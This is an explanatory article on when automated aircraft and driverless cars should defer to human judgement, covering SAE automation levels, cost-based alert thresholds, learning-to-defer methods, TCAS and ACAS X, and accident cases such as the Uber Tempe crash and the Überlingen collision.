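# Safety assurance for autonomous aircraft and vehicles: when automated decisions should defer to human judgement

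## What it means for an automated aircraft or car to defer to a person

Automated aircraft and cars carry out tasks that pilots and drivers used to perform, such as steering, holding a speed and keeping clear of other traffic. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that such a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. Part of that work concerns when a person, rather than the machine, should decide what happens.

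A driverless car on a wet night might come to a dip in the road where water covers both lanes. Its sensors detect the water's surface but not its depth. The car can proceed, stop, ask a person elsewhere what to do, or hand over the driving. Proceeding does no harm if the water is ankle-deep, but deeper water may strand or float the car. Stopping keeps the car dry for now but leaves it in a traffic lane, perhaps with the water still rising. A person in a control room might know the road, or might see only the water's surface on a screen. Handing over requires someone aboard who can drive, or an employee who must first travel to the car.

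A missed deferral occurs when a system should have turned to a person or a fallback but didn't, such as when a car drives into deep water. A needless deferral occurs when the system could have done just as well alone, such as when a car stops to ask a human about a puddle it could have crossed. Stopping there blocks traffic and takes up the attention of someone whom another car may need more. Designers balance these two errors by setting a decision threshold, which is the value of an estimate, such as a probability or a time to collision, at which the system changes what it does.

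An automated system defers to a person when engineers have built it so that, at a certain point, its next action depends on that person's judgement. The word describes a design and does not imply respect or modesty in the software. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) advises against terms such as "teaming" and "assistant" because they can give pilots a wrong idea of what a system can do, and "deferring" needs the same caution.

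### Four forms of deference

Asking a question leaves the vehicle under automated control. The system reports something it cannot resolve, a person replies, and the software uses the reply in its own driving. The industry calls this remote assistance when the person is elsewhere and gives a driverless vehicle information or advice without steering it. At the flooded dip, the reply might be that the road is closed and the car should turn round.

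When an automated car transfers control, it issues a transition demand, also called a takeover request, and the driver then steers and brakes. This requires much more of the driver than answering a question, because the driver has to understand the scene and act on it immediately.

In an override, the person acts first and the system yields. Under the roles that the standards body SAE International sets out for driving automation, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a driver-support system disengages as soon as the driver requests it. Similarly, Blanks, Cook and colleagues note in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control* that the pilot at the controls can often revoke an autopilot's authority in flight. Some systems do not yield in this way near the edge of what the aircraft can survive. Envelope protection, for instance, uses flight-control limits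 to stop or discourage a pilot from exceeding safe speed, angle or load.

A refusal to operate usually comes before automated driving begins. According to an SAE chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), automated features limited to certain conditions "will not operate unless all required conditions are met". The refusal returns the decision to a person, who may drive manually, wait or take another route. It counts as deference only if there is such a person and they have options to choose from. When a car without a steering wheel stays in its depot during a storm, the fleet operator makes the decision and the passenger has no say in it.

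### Failure, supervision and alerts

A system does not defer to a person merely by ceasing to work, though the two are easy to confuse in aviation. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) describe how conventional automation disconnects when it meets a situation beyond its certified capability, such as too many inconsistent sensor readings, and leaves the pilots to "save the day". Their example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice crystals blocked the probes that supply airspeed data. The recommended procedure for pilots in that situation is to hold pitch and thrust constant. An automated system could offer to do the same while the crew looked for the fault, although nobody could certify that this would be safe. A fault may trigger the disconnection, but designers decide what the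 pilots receive at that moment and how much warning they get. A well-designed transfer gives them a flyable aircraft and some account of what has gone wrong.

Supervision differs from deference in who must notice the problem. A driver who supervises steering and speed automation has to watch the road throughout and step in without any request from the system. The design therefore relies constantly on human judgement, which the driver may not be exercising. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) defines a person's role by what the person is expected to do under the design, regardless of what they do in practice, so a driver who has stopped watching the road still has the role of driver.

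An alert does not necessarily change who does what. SAE International excludes warnings from its taxonomy because they neither automate the driving nor alter the driver's role in it. A chime that means "water ahead" informs a driver who is already in charge. If the car is driving itself and the chime requires the person to take the wheel, the chime is part of a transfer of control. The taxonomy also excludes automatic emergency braking, because the system intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's job.

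### Who provides the fallback

Fallback is what the person or system does when the automation can no longer operate normally. The six SAE levels, best known as a scale of how much a car can do, also specify who has to provide the fallback, which is the most useful part for understanding deference.

| Level | What the automation does | Who provides the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | The driver |
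| 1 | Steering or speed | The driver, who supervises throughout |
| 2 | Steering and speed | The driver, who supervises throughout |
| 3 | All the driving, under defined conditions | A user who must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | All the driving, under defined conditions | The system |
| 5 | All the driving, wherever a human could drive | The system |

At Levels 3 to 5, the hardware and software together form an automated driving system (ADS). The level describes the feature engaged at the time, so the same car can operate at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on the next.

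The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most here. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, explains that a person might have to drive a Level 3 car to maintain safety, but a Level 4 car only to reach the destination. At the flooded dip, a Level 3 car may therefore rely on its user to keep everyone out of the water. A Level 4 car must do that itself, though it may then leave its passengers short of their destination.

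A car that can drive itself may still need a person's help when something goes wrong. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, an entry in a European glossary, explains that a Level 3 system can do all the driving in its intended conditions and still be unable to provide the fallback in every case. Such a car might pull over by itself where there is a clear shoulder but need its user where there is none. It cannot guarantee that it will reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, usually stopped state to which a vehicle brings itself when a trip cannot continue. Reaching that condition in some circumstances does not make it a Level 4 system.

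The "defined conditions" in the table are the operational design domain, meaning the road types, speeds, visibility, weather and other conditions for which designers built the system. In March 2026, the law firm Sidley wrote that draft United Nations rules would require manufacturers to describe geographic limits, lighting and the behaviour of other road users, among other things. Such limits are useful only to the extent that the system can detect when it has crossed them. For example, "no flooded roads" is easy to specify, but a car that cannot measure water depth cannot reliably detect when it has reached one.

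A manufacturer uses a safety case to argue that all of this works together. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The first global rules for fully driverless systems, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026, are based on this approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

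### Aircraft, cars and cars with no driver

A car in difficulty can usually stop, even if in a bad place, but someone or something must control an aircraft until it lands. Alves and colleagues consider an airliner with a single pilot, who may be fighting a cockpit fire when the automation reaches its limits. The automation would then need a "never give up" capability to keep flying in conditions for which nobody has certified it. They point to United flight 232 in 1989, whose pilots lost all hydraulic power and steered with engine thrust. An adaptive controller could attempt the same, but no regulator could approve it as safe in the usual sense. Alves and colleagues would relax the certification requirements for such emergencies, while guarding against designers using the exemption to avoid certifying hard cases that need it, and against the system entering the mode without reason.

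Driverless cars can stop, but nobody aboard has the job of taking over. Passengers may be children or asleep, and the car may have no controls for them to use. A remote adviser can help only while the communication link works and the car can safely wait.

The FAA framework sorts automated tasks into four categories. Assistive automation helps a pilot who performs the task, while supervised automation performs the task as the pilot watches. "Alternative" automation needs no watching while it runs, but the pilot must handle some conditions. "Autonomous" automation, a term the FAA applies to tasks and never to whole aircraft, leaves the pilot no means of performing the task, so it must respond properly in all possible operating conditions. This standard is stricter than Level 4 for cars, largely because a car can stop.

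### Rules and discretion

There is a case for having software follow fixed rules rather than defer to a person as often as possible. Software can apply a rule faster than a person can take in the situation, and can apply it the same way on every trip. Engineers can also test a rule before anyone relies on it. Alves and colleagues build on this last advantage by proposing an independent monitor that checks both the automation and the human pilot against a simple model of safe flight. The logic for deciding when to raise the landing gear may be complicated, but the monitor's rule might be only that the gear should be up above 5,000 feet or 250 knots, except in emergencies. The FAA also credits the spread of automation with reducing mid-air collisions, loss of control and flights into terrain.

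People can also be confidently wrong. Alves and colleagues observe that in many crashes the pilot flying misjudges the situation and holds to that judgement despite overwhelming evidence and the crew's protests. They cite Air India flight 855 in 1978, where deferring to the pilot would not have made the flight safer.

The words "except in emergencies" leave room for human discretion, which is needed because a rule covers only the situations its writers imagined. According to the FAA framework, designers struggle to anticipate the variety of aircraft, pilots and conditions in real operations, and pilots have traditionally dealt with what the designers missed. Machine learning does not obviously solve this problem, because systems that learn emergency procedures, Alves and colleagues argue, learn only the ones they have seen. But the argument for discretion holds only if people are fit to exercise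 it, and automation can erode that fitness. According to the FAA, pilots who routinely use automated systems may lack the practice to do a task when the automation is unavailable.

Section 91.3 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), makes the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the flight rules in that part of the code, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency", and must send a written report if the regulator requests one. FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) adds that a pilot who uses this authority to depart from an air traffic control clearance must also notify controllers as soon as possible.

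Whether software could ever hold this power is an open question. Blanks and colleagues separate authority, the power to make decisions, from accountability, the obligation to answer for them. They find it logical that only people and their organisations can be accountable, even when they delegate authority to a machine. They also raise the possibility that an airline could write certain deviations in advance, as contingency procedures for a regulator to approve. This would work for foreseen emergencies by turning the deviations into rules, but it would not cover unforeseen emergencies, for which section 91.3 is most valuable.

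### What a design has to specify

Any arrangement for deferring to a person must specify what triggers the deferral, who decides, how long that person has, and what happens if they don't answer or answer wrongly.

A trigger for deferring can be a measurement, a fault or a boundary of the operational design domain. At the flooded dip, the car cannot measure the water's depth, so the trigger has to be something it can detect, such as standing water across the whole lane. The decision should go to someone who has more information than the system and the authority to act on it. A remote assistant with reports from the road authority may qualify, but one with only the car's camera feed adds little beyond a second opinion.

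Time is often the tightest constraint. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres during a ten-second wait for a reply. If it requests a decision about water on the road ahead without first slowing or stopping, it may drive into the water before the answer arrives.

The design needs a default for when the person does not respond. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the example of a Level 3 user who fails to respond, after which the vehicle resorts to a measure such as stopping in its lane. A wrong answer is harder to provide for, because the system must generally trust a person's word over its own estimate, yet have some grounds for doubting it in a particular case. Alves and colleagues would let a human pilot override the automation and register an explicit disagreement with it, which engineers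 could study afterwards. That helps later flights, but if a remote assistant tells a car to drive on into a metre of water, only a limit built into the car can still stop it.

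## How decision thresholds are set

The usual way to set a decision threshold is to compare what the two possible mistakes cost. Suppose software estimates that a hazard is present with probability p, and can either act on it, say by stopping, or carry on. Stopping for nothing costs C_false, carrying on into a real hazard costs C_miss, and a correct choice costs nothing. Stopping is a mistake only if the hazard is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Carrying on is a mistake only if the hazard is there, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Stopping is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

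p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harms from the two mistakes, so the units do not matter. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. For the flooded dip, suppose, as an invented figure, that entering an impassable road is 200 times as bad as stopping needlessly. The car should then stop whenever p exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. In cases right at that threshold, 200 of every 201 stops would be needless, yet stopping would do no more harm on average than driving on. A large share of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that engineers chose a threshold badly.

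The rule also gives the weighting that an existing threshold implies. Setting a car to stop only when p reaches 5% means treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a needless stop, whether or not anyone at the company discussed that figure.

### Adding the option to ask

The idea of withholding an automated decision comes from pattern recognition, where engineers call it rejection. Chow (1970) described the optimum rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. In its simplest form, an error carries a loss of 1, a rejection carries a smaller loss d, and the classifier rejects a case when the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds d. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the model behind this rule, known as the cost-based model.

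Chow's rule puts a fixed price on rejection, regardless of how well anyone handles the rejected case. Deference needs more than that, because the person who receives the question can also be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat the machine and the expert as one system and count the loss from whichever of them decides. On that basis the car should ask when:

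machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of asking

The machine's expected loss is that of the lower-loss choice it could make alone. The penalty for asking a person covers the delay and that person's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses the same structure, with a penalty for the expert's error plus a fixed penalty for consulting them.

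To continue the invented example, suppose that asking costs 0.3 and that the person gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, whether the road is passable or not. The expected costs are:

- carrying on: 200p
- stopping: 1 − p
- asking: 0.3 + 0.05 × (200p + 1 − p), which comes to 0.35 + 9.95p

The car should drive on if p is below about 0.2%, ask if p is between about 0.2% and 5.9%, and stop if p is higher. Each action has the lowest expected loss in its range.

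Above the upper edge, a 6% chance of deep water, the car stops without asking a person, even though the road is still very probably clear. If the water is deep, the person has a 5% chance of sending the car into it, and at the upper edge this risk starts to outweigh the disadvantage of a needless stop.

The band in which the car should ask narrows as the penalty for asking rises. If the remote staff are busy and the penalty doubles to 0.6, the band runs from about 0.3% to 3.2%. Asking is most valuable at p = 0.5%, where stopping and going each have an expected loss of about 1. The person's own errors there add about 0.1 to the expected loss of asking, so once the penalty reaches about 0.9, the car should never ask.

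A less reliable person has a similar effect:

| Person's error rate | Asking is best when p is between |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% and 5.9% |
| 10% | 0.2% and 2.9% |
| 20% | 0.3% and 1.2% |
| 30% | 0.4% and 0.7% |
| 35% | Never |

Human errors lower the upper edge more when the person wrongly says "go" than when they wrongly say "stop". If the person wrongly says "go" 20% of the time and wrongly says "stop" 5% of the time, the upper edge falls from 5.9% to 1.6%. With those rates swapped, it falls only to 4.6%. A company that measures only the overall accuracy of its remote staff would miss this difference.

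### Learning when the person is likely to be right

The person's error rate must be the rate for the cases that the car refers to them, which are likely to be harder than average. Someone who misjudges 5% of all road scenes might misjudge 30% of those with murky water at night, because the murk obscures the scene for both the camera and the person looking at its picture. If engineers designed the car using the 5% figure, it would refer the decision to the person at p = 3%, where the true expected cost would be about 2.4, compared with about 1 for stopping.

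Mozannar and Sontag's method learns from samples of the expert's decisions. It trains a classifier, which makes predictions, together with a "rejector", which determines whether to use the prediction or pass the case to the expert. The rejector can learn, for example, that a person judges roadworks reliably but water depth poorly. The classifier can specialise in the cases that are not passed on.

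Training such a pair directly on the number of mistakes is impractical because that number changes in jumps as the software adjusts. Mozannar and Sontag instead use a smooth loss function that generalises cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. They prove that this substitute is consistent, which roughly means that a flexible enough model with enough data will learn the best rule for the original losses.

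Vehicle operators may struggle to supply the data. A fleet's logs contain a person's answer only where a car asked for one, so they give little evidence of how well people would have handled the other cases. People also tire, gain experience and change shifts. Researchers have studied problems of this kind. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work from 2025 on missing expert annotations and on controlling how much work each expert receives, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) concerns experts who vary.

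### How aircraft choose collision alerts

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If another aircraft becomes a threat, TCAS gives the pilot a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold. There is no time to consult anyone, so the designers mainly have to decide when TCAS should alert.

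TCAS uses time rather than probability. It divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach, and similarly estimates the time until both aircraft are at the same altitude. It issues an advisory only when both times fall below set limits. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet the limit is 25 seconds, so two aircraft closing at 480 knots would reach the horizontal limit when 3.3 nautical miles apart. The limit rises to 35 seconds above 20,000 feet and drops to 15 seconds near the lowest altitudes at which TCAS issues these advisories.

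A test based only on time fails when one aircraft slowly drifts towards another. Two aircraft closing at 30 knots are only about 0.2 nautical miles apart when 25 seconds remain. TCAS therefore also applies a minimum distance, 0.55 nautical miles in that altitude band, and a similar minimum for the difference in altitude.

Once TCAS has decided to alert, it projects a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds and then accelerates at 0.25 g. It picks the direction that separates the aircraft more, then the gentlest vertical speed that gives enough separation. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes many further rules and settings that engineers added to compensate for sensor noise and variation among pilots.

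These rules assign no explicit penalty to a false alarm. Engineers balanced protection against false alarms indirectly through the time limits, since longer limits protect more airspace but also produce more alerts. The straight-line projection adds further alerts because it can carry a climbing airliner into the path of an aircraft above, even though the airliner will normally level off 1,000 feet below it. In US monitoring data reported by Kochenderfer and colleagues, about half of all advisories came from aircraft flying under visual rules with a normal 500-foot vertical separation. According to an FAA presentation, an advisory does not necessarily indicate a near mid-air collision or a breach of separation standards.

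In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025), the laboratory's James Kuchar describes TCAS as safe but rigid and prone to false alarms when aircraft fly close together. Aircraft now fly close together more often than when engineers designed TCAS in the 1980s.

#### Replacing time limits with costs

ACAS X, the intended successor, follows the cost rule at the start of this section much more closely. Its designers start with a probabilistic model of how two aircraft may move over the next few seconds, then assign a large cost to a near mid-air collision, a small cost to issuing an advisory, and further costs to reversing an advisory or requiring a steeper climb or descent.

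A computer uses dynamic programming to work backwards from the moment of possible collision. For each combination of relative altitude, vertical speeds and time remaining, it calculates the expected penalty for every available action, including doing nothing, and stores the results in a table. Kochenderfer and colleagues put the number of combinations at up to 10 million and the computing time at about 10 minutes. In flight, the system consults the table once a second and selects the action with the lowest penalty. Because its sensors are imperfect, it looks up a range of possible positions and weights each by its probability.

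An engineer would not readily have written down the resulting thresholds. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the best action in the table can be to wait briefly to see which one ends up higher, because an early instruction might be wrong and need reversing. TCAS does not include this delay. Neither does the simple formula above, which compares acting with not acting, although a real system can often act a second later with better information.

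The table also depends on how quickly its designers assume pilots respond. In a simplified version in which every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, the best action with less than five seconds left is not to alert, since no alert could help. If some pilots respond faster, late alerts become worthwhile. The full ACAS X model allows for a wide range of response delays.

#### The trade between risk and alerts

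Analysts measure collision avoidance systems by their risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision when the system is used divided by the probability when it is not. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) put the ratio for TCAS version 7.1 at 1.59% when both aircraft respond to their advisories, 9.61% when one does not respond, and 12.29% when only one aircraft has TCAS.

In early simulations reported by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the ratio was 0.0896 with TCAS and 0.0480 with ACAS X. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts overall, and 56% fewer for aircraft with the normal 500-foot separation. These ratios cannot be compared with the 2018 ones because the ratio depends heavily on which encounters each team simulated.

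In a larger comparison, EUROCONTROL, which supports air traffic management across Europe, simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) found that ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, cut the number of advisories by about 60%. ACAS Xa also improved safety by 16% to 24% when pilots followed the advisories, and by about 47% when one pilot did not.

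Raising an alert threshold normally reduces needless alerts but increases missed hazards, and lowering it does the reverse. The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X improved on both because it has a better model of which encounters are dangerous, so it can withhold an alert in one case and alert early in another.

However, ACAS Xa issued advisories in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. The aircraft were converging very slowly in all the encounters without an ACAS Xa advisory, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety from these cases in simulation. It still recommended using training material to warn pilots to expect some very close encounters without an advisory. TCAS was also slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system.

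FlightGlobal reports that European Union rules have accepted either system since 10 March 2025 on aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats or above 5.7 tonnes. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), published that April, said it was unclear when the first equipped aircraft would begin flying in Europe because some components still awaited approval.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own developmental automated driving system (ADS), and one employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the system. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the ADS detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

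The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with each change it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it often treated her as stationary, and at other times it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It did not determine that she was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

A second design choice then took effect. Uber defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. Uber told investigators it was concerned that false alarms could cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

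When the second ended, the car still could not avoid the woman within its braking limits. The design did not allow hard braking only to reduce the force of a crash, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, just before it hit her.

Uber had good reason to worry about false alarms, since a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a developmental system. But suppression amounts to deferring to the operator, and here the risk was far out of proportion to the benefit. The suppression took one second of the 1.2 available, and the operator received no alert when it began. She had spent 34% of the moving part of the trip looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where her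 phone was, and was looking down at the time, so she had almost no chance of preventing the crash within that second.

The rule against braking only to reduce the severity of a crash was a separate mistake in weighing harm. It treated a collision at 39 mph as no worse than a slower one, although slower collisions generally do less harm to pedestrians. The NTSB concluded that the rule increased the risk of testing on public roads, and Uber removed it after the crash.

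A better emergency threshold would probably not have saved the woman by itself. Uber limited abrupt braking, so full braking could take up to 1.4 seconds to build, which was roughly all the time that remained. More time was lost earlier, when the software had detected her but failed for more than four seconds to recognise her as a hazard. Lowering the threshold does little good when the estimated risk is close to zero.

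Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

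### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

The cost rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that when the system reports a 2% chance of a hazard, a hazard is present about 2% of the time. In the flooded-road example, suppose the true chance is 1% but the car estimates 0.1%. It drives on, at an expected cost of 2, when asking would have cost about 0.45.

Checking calibration is hardest at the low probabilities where the important thresholds lie. If a car estimates a 0.2% chance of a hazard on 1,000 occasions and is well calibrated, engineers should expect about two real hazards. But if the true rate were 0.4%, they would still see two or fewer almost a quarter of the time. Telling these rates apart takes many thousands of cases, each with a reliable record of whether the hazard was real.

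*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the probability estimates are wrong. It proposes a different threshold for each class of object, which worked better in tests on remote-sensing images. In a car, the same approach might mean a lower threshold for anything that could be a pedestrian, if the software tends to be overconfident about pedestrians.

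#### Base rates

The rarer a hazard is, the less likely an alarm is to be correct. A water detector might flag 99% of impassable roads and wrongly flag 1% of passable ones. If one road in 10,000 is impassable, an alarm means about a 1% chance that the road ahead is impassable, because false alarms far outnumber true ones. With the costs used above, the car should ask a person. If heavy rain raises the rate to one road in 100, the same alarm means a 50% chance, and the car should stop without asking.

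A detector's accuracy in testing is not enough to set the threshold, particularly if half the roads in the test scenes were flooded. Software trained on such scenes may report probabilities of flooding that are far too high for an ordinary day, when far fewer roads are flooded.

Collision alerts are very rare in aviation. EUROCONTROL counted 1,242 initial advisories in just over nine million flight hours over core European airspace, or one in about 7,250 hours. Even with a very small chance of a false alarm in each second of flight, false alarms would soon outnumber real threats. Crews who receive needless advisories may also learn to ignore necessary ones, so the harm from a false alarm includes some later misses.

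#### Unfamiliar inputs

Calibration describes performance on cases like those in the test data. It gives no assurance about a scene unlike any of them, where the software may still report high confidence.

At Tempe, Uber's software could not assume that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk intended to cross, though it could sometimes predict a crossing if it tracked and classified the person consistently. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators had reported encountering people who crossed mid-block. The repeated changes of label were a sign that the software had not reliably identified the object. A designer could program the car to slow down or alert the operator when this happens, even if the estimated probability of a collision is low. After the crash, Uber instead changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes.

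ACAS X has also had trouble with cases outside its model. In the 2012 simulations, it issued over a third more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, which its designers had not explicitly modelled. A later extension, ACAS Xo, lets pilots designate a particular aircraft for different treatment in such operations. The European encounter model is similarly limited because EUROCONTROL built it from radar data recorded mainly in 2015 and 2016. EUROCONTROL therefore recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service for risks absent from that data.

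Cross-checking can catch some bad inputs before they affect a probability. ACAS Xa can use the positions that other aircraft broadcast from satellite navigation, but jamming or deliberate falsification can corrupt these. The system checks them against replies to its own radio interrogations, and if the two disagree, it stops using the broadcasts to generate advisories. This check requires a second source, which a car with only a camera view of the water doesn't have.

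#### Who sets the costs

Experiments can test whether the car's probability estimates are calibrated, but they can't determine how many needless stops are worth accepting to prevent one flooded car. In the example, if the penalty for entering an impassable road rises from 200 to 1,000, the car asks remote staff only when the estimated probability that the road is impassable is between about 0.04% and 1.3%, so it would stop in many cases where it previously asked. Passengers, drivers stuck behind the car, emergency services and the company that pays the remote staff could each reasonably prefer a different figure.

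The ACAS X team tuned its logic by trial and review. Experts set targets for certain outcomes or gave general recommendations, such as keeping reversed advisories to a minimum. Engineers then adjusted the logic, tested it on recorded and simulated encounters, and returned the results for another review. By 2012 they had completed six sets of runs. The final costs in the logic therefore reflect the behaviour the experts would accept, rather than a measurement of how bad a collision or an alert is. Uber chose its own braking limits and its one-second delay, and the NTSB found that federal guidance at the time provided no means of evaluating an automated driving system.

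## Who has the final say when pilot and machine disagree

Even when engineers set a threshold carefully, a pilot will sometimes disagree with what the machine does on reaching it. Final authority is the power to decide what the aircraft does in that situation. It is distinct from responsibility for the outcome, and both are distinct from the physical ability to override the computer, which depends on whether the controls let a person's input prevail.

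A person can have authority over an aircraft, control of it or responsibility for it without having all three. US law gives the captain final authority, but the flight computers on a modern Airbus normally prevent the captain from banking beyond 67 degrees. A first officer can move the controls against the captain's wishes but has no authority to do so. An air traffic controller is responsible for keeping aircraft apart and issues binding instructions, but cannot move any aircraft.

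Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, said in a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026) that a pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. A designer who removes the means of taking authority back therefore leaves the pilot responsible for an outcome the pilot cannot change. ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026) gives engineers a way to check whether authority matches responsibility in a design, but does not specify which responsibilities should go to the pilot.

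### Hard and soft limits

Every airliner has limits on speed, bank, load and angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. On fly-by-wire aircraft, computers translate the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, so designers can build these limits into the software.

Airbus uses hard limits, which pilots cannot exceed under "normal law", the control rules that apply when everything works. A pilot who pulls the sidestick fully back gets the highest angle of attack the computers allow, and the computers also cap the load at 2.5 g with the flaps retracted. Some failures switch the aircraft to other laws with fewer protections, and a crew can force that change by switching off certain air-data units. Boeing's 777 and 787 have soft limits. The controls resist the pilot as the aircraft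 nears a stall or banks beyond about 35 degrees, but a pilot who uses enough force can overpower them.

The case for hard limits is that safe flight almost never requires exceeding them, and that a computer can hold an aircraft at its limit more precisely than a frightened pilot, who may pull too hard and stall, or too gently and hit a hill. With a hard limit, the pilot can pull the stick fully back at once and leave the precision to the computer. This case depends on the computers being able to measure how close the aircraft is to the limit.

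This last assumption failed on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao on 5 November 2014. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at similar readings, so the computers rejected the third, which was correct. They then treated the aircraft as close to a stall and lowered the nose. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew could stop the descent by holding the stick back, but could not cancel the protection until they switched off an air-data unit.

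The argument for soft limits is that designers leave a margin beyond them. An airliner's structure must survive 1.5 times the highest load expected in service, and using some of that margin may be better than flying into a mountain. Sensors can also be wrong, so someone should be able to overrule them. But the argument holds only if pilots can tell a real emergency or a sensor fault from their own mistake.

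Colgan Air flight 3407 stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The aircraft, a Bombardier Q400, had a stick pusher, which moves the control column forward to escape a stall. Like Boeing's soft limits, the pusher yields to a pilot who pulls hard enough. The captain pulled back when the stall warning activated and kept pulling against the pusher. A hard limit would probably have prevented the stall.

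Neither case shows which design is safer overall. That depends on how often false data causes the computers to act wrongly, compared with how often pilots override a correct protection. Both are rare, and the two manufacturers' fleets differ in too many other ways for accident rates to show the effect of this one choice.

### The Überlingen collision

When two aircraft are in conflict, the air traffic controller may also disagree with the machine. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft approached each other at right angles at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One was a Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard, and the other was a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the sequence of events to the second.

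A controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft alone while his colleague rested, an arrangement managers had tolerated for years. He was working at two desks on two radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus landing at Friedrichshafen took up much of his attention. Maintenance work had put the radar into a fallback mode without its visual conflict warning, and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were out. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning of the conflict two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich but could not get through.

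To preserve the required separation, Zurich had to tell the Tupolev to descend by 21:33:49. The instruction came a minute late.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew starts down; TCAS advises "climb" | TCAS advises "descend"; the captain complies |
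| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent"; the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb; the crew keeps descending | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no official duty on that flight pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down." The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the column, and the descent stopped steepening. Then the controller repeated his instruction to descend, and the pilot pushed the column forward again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

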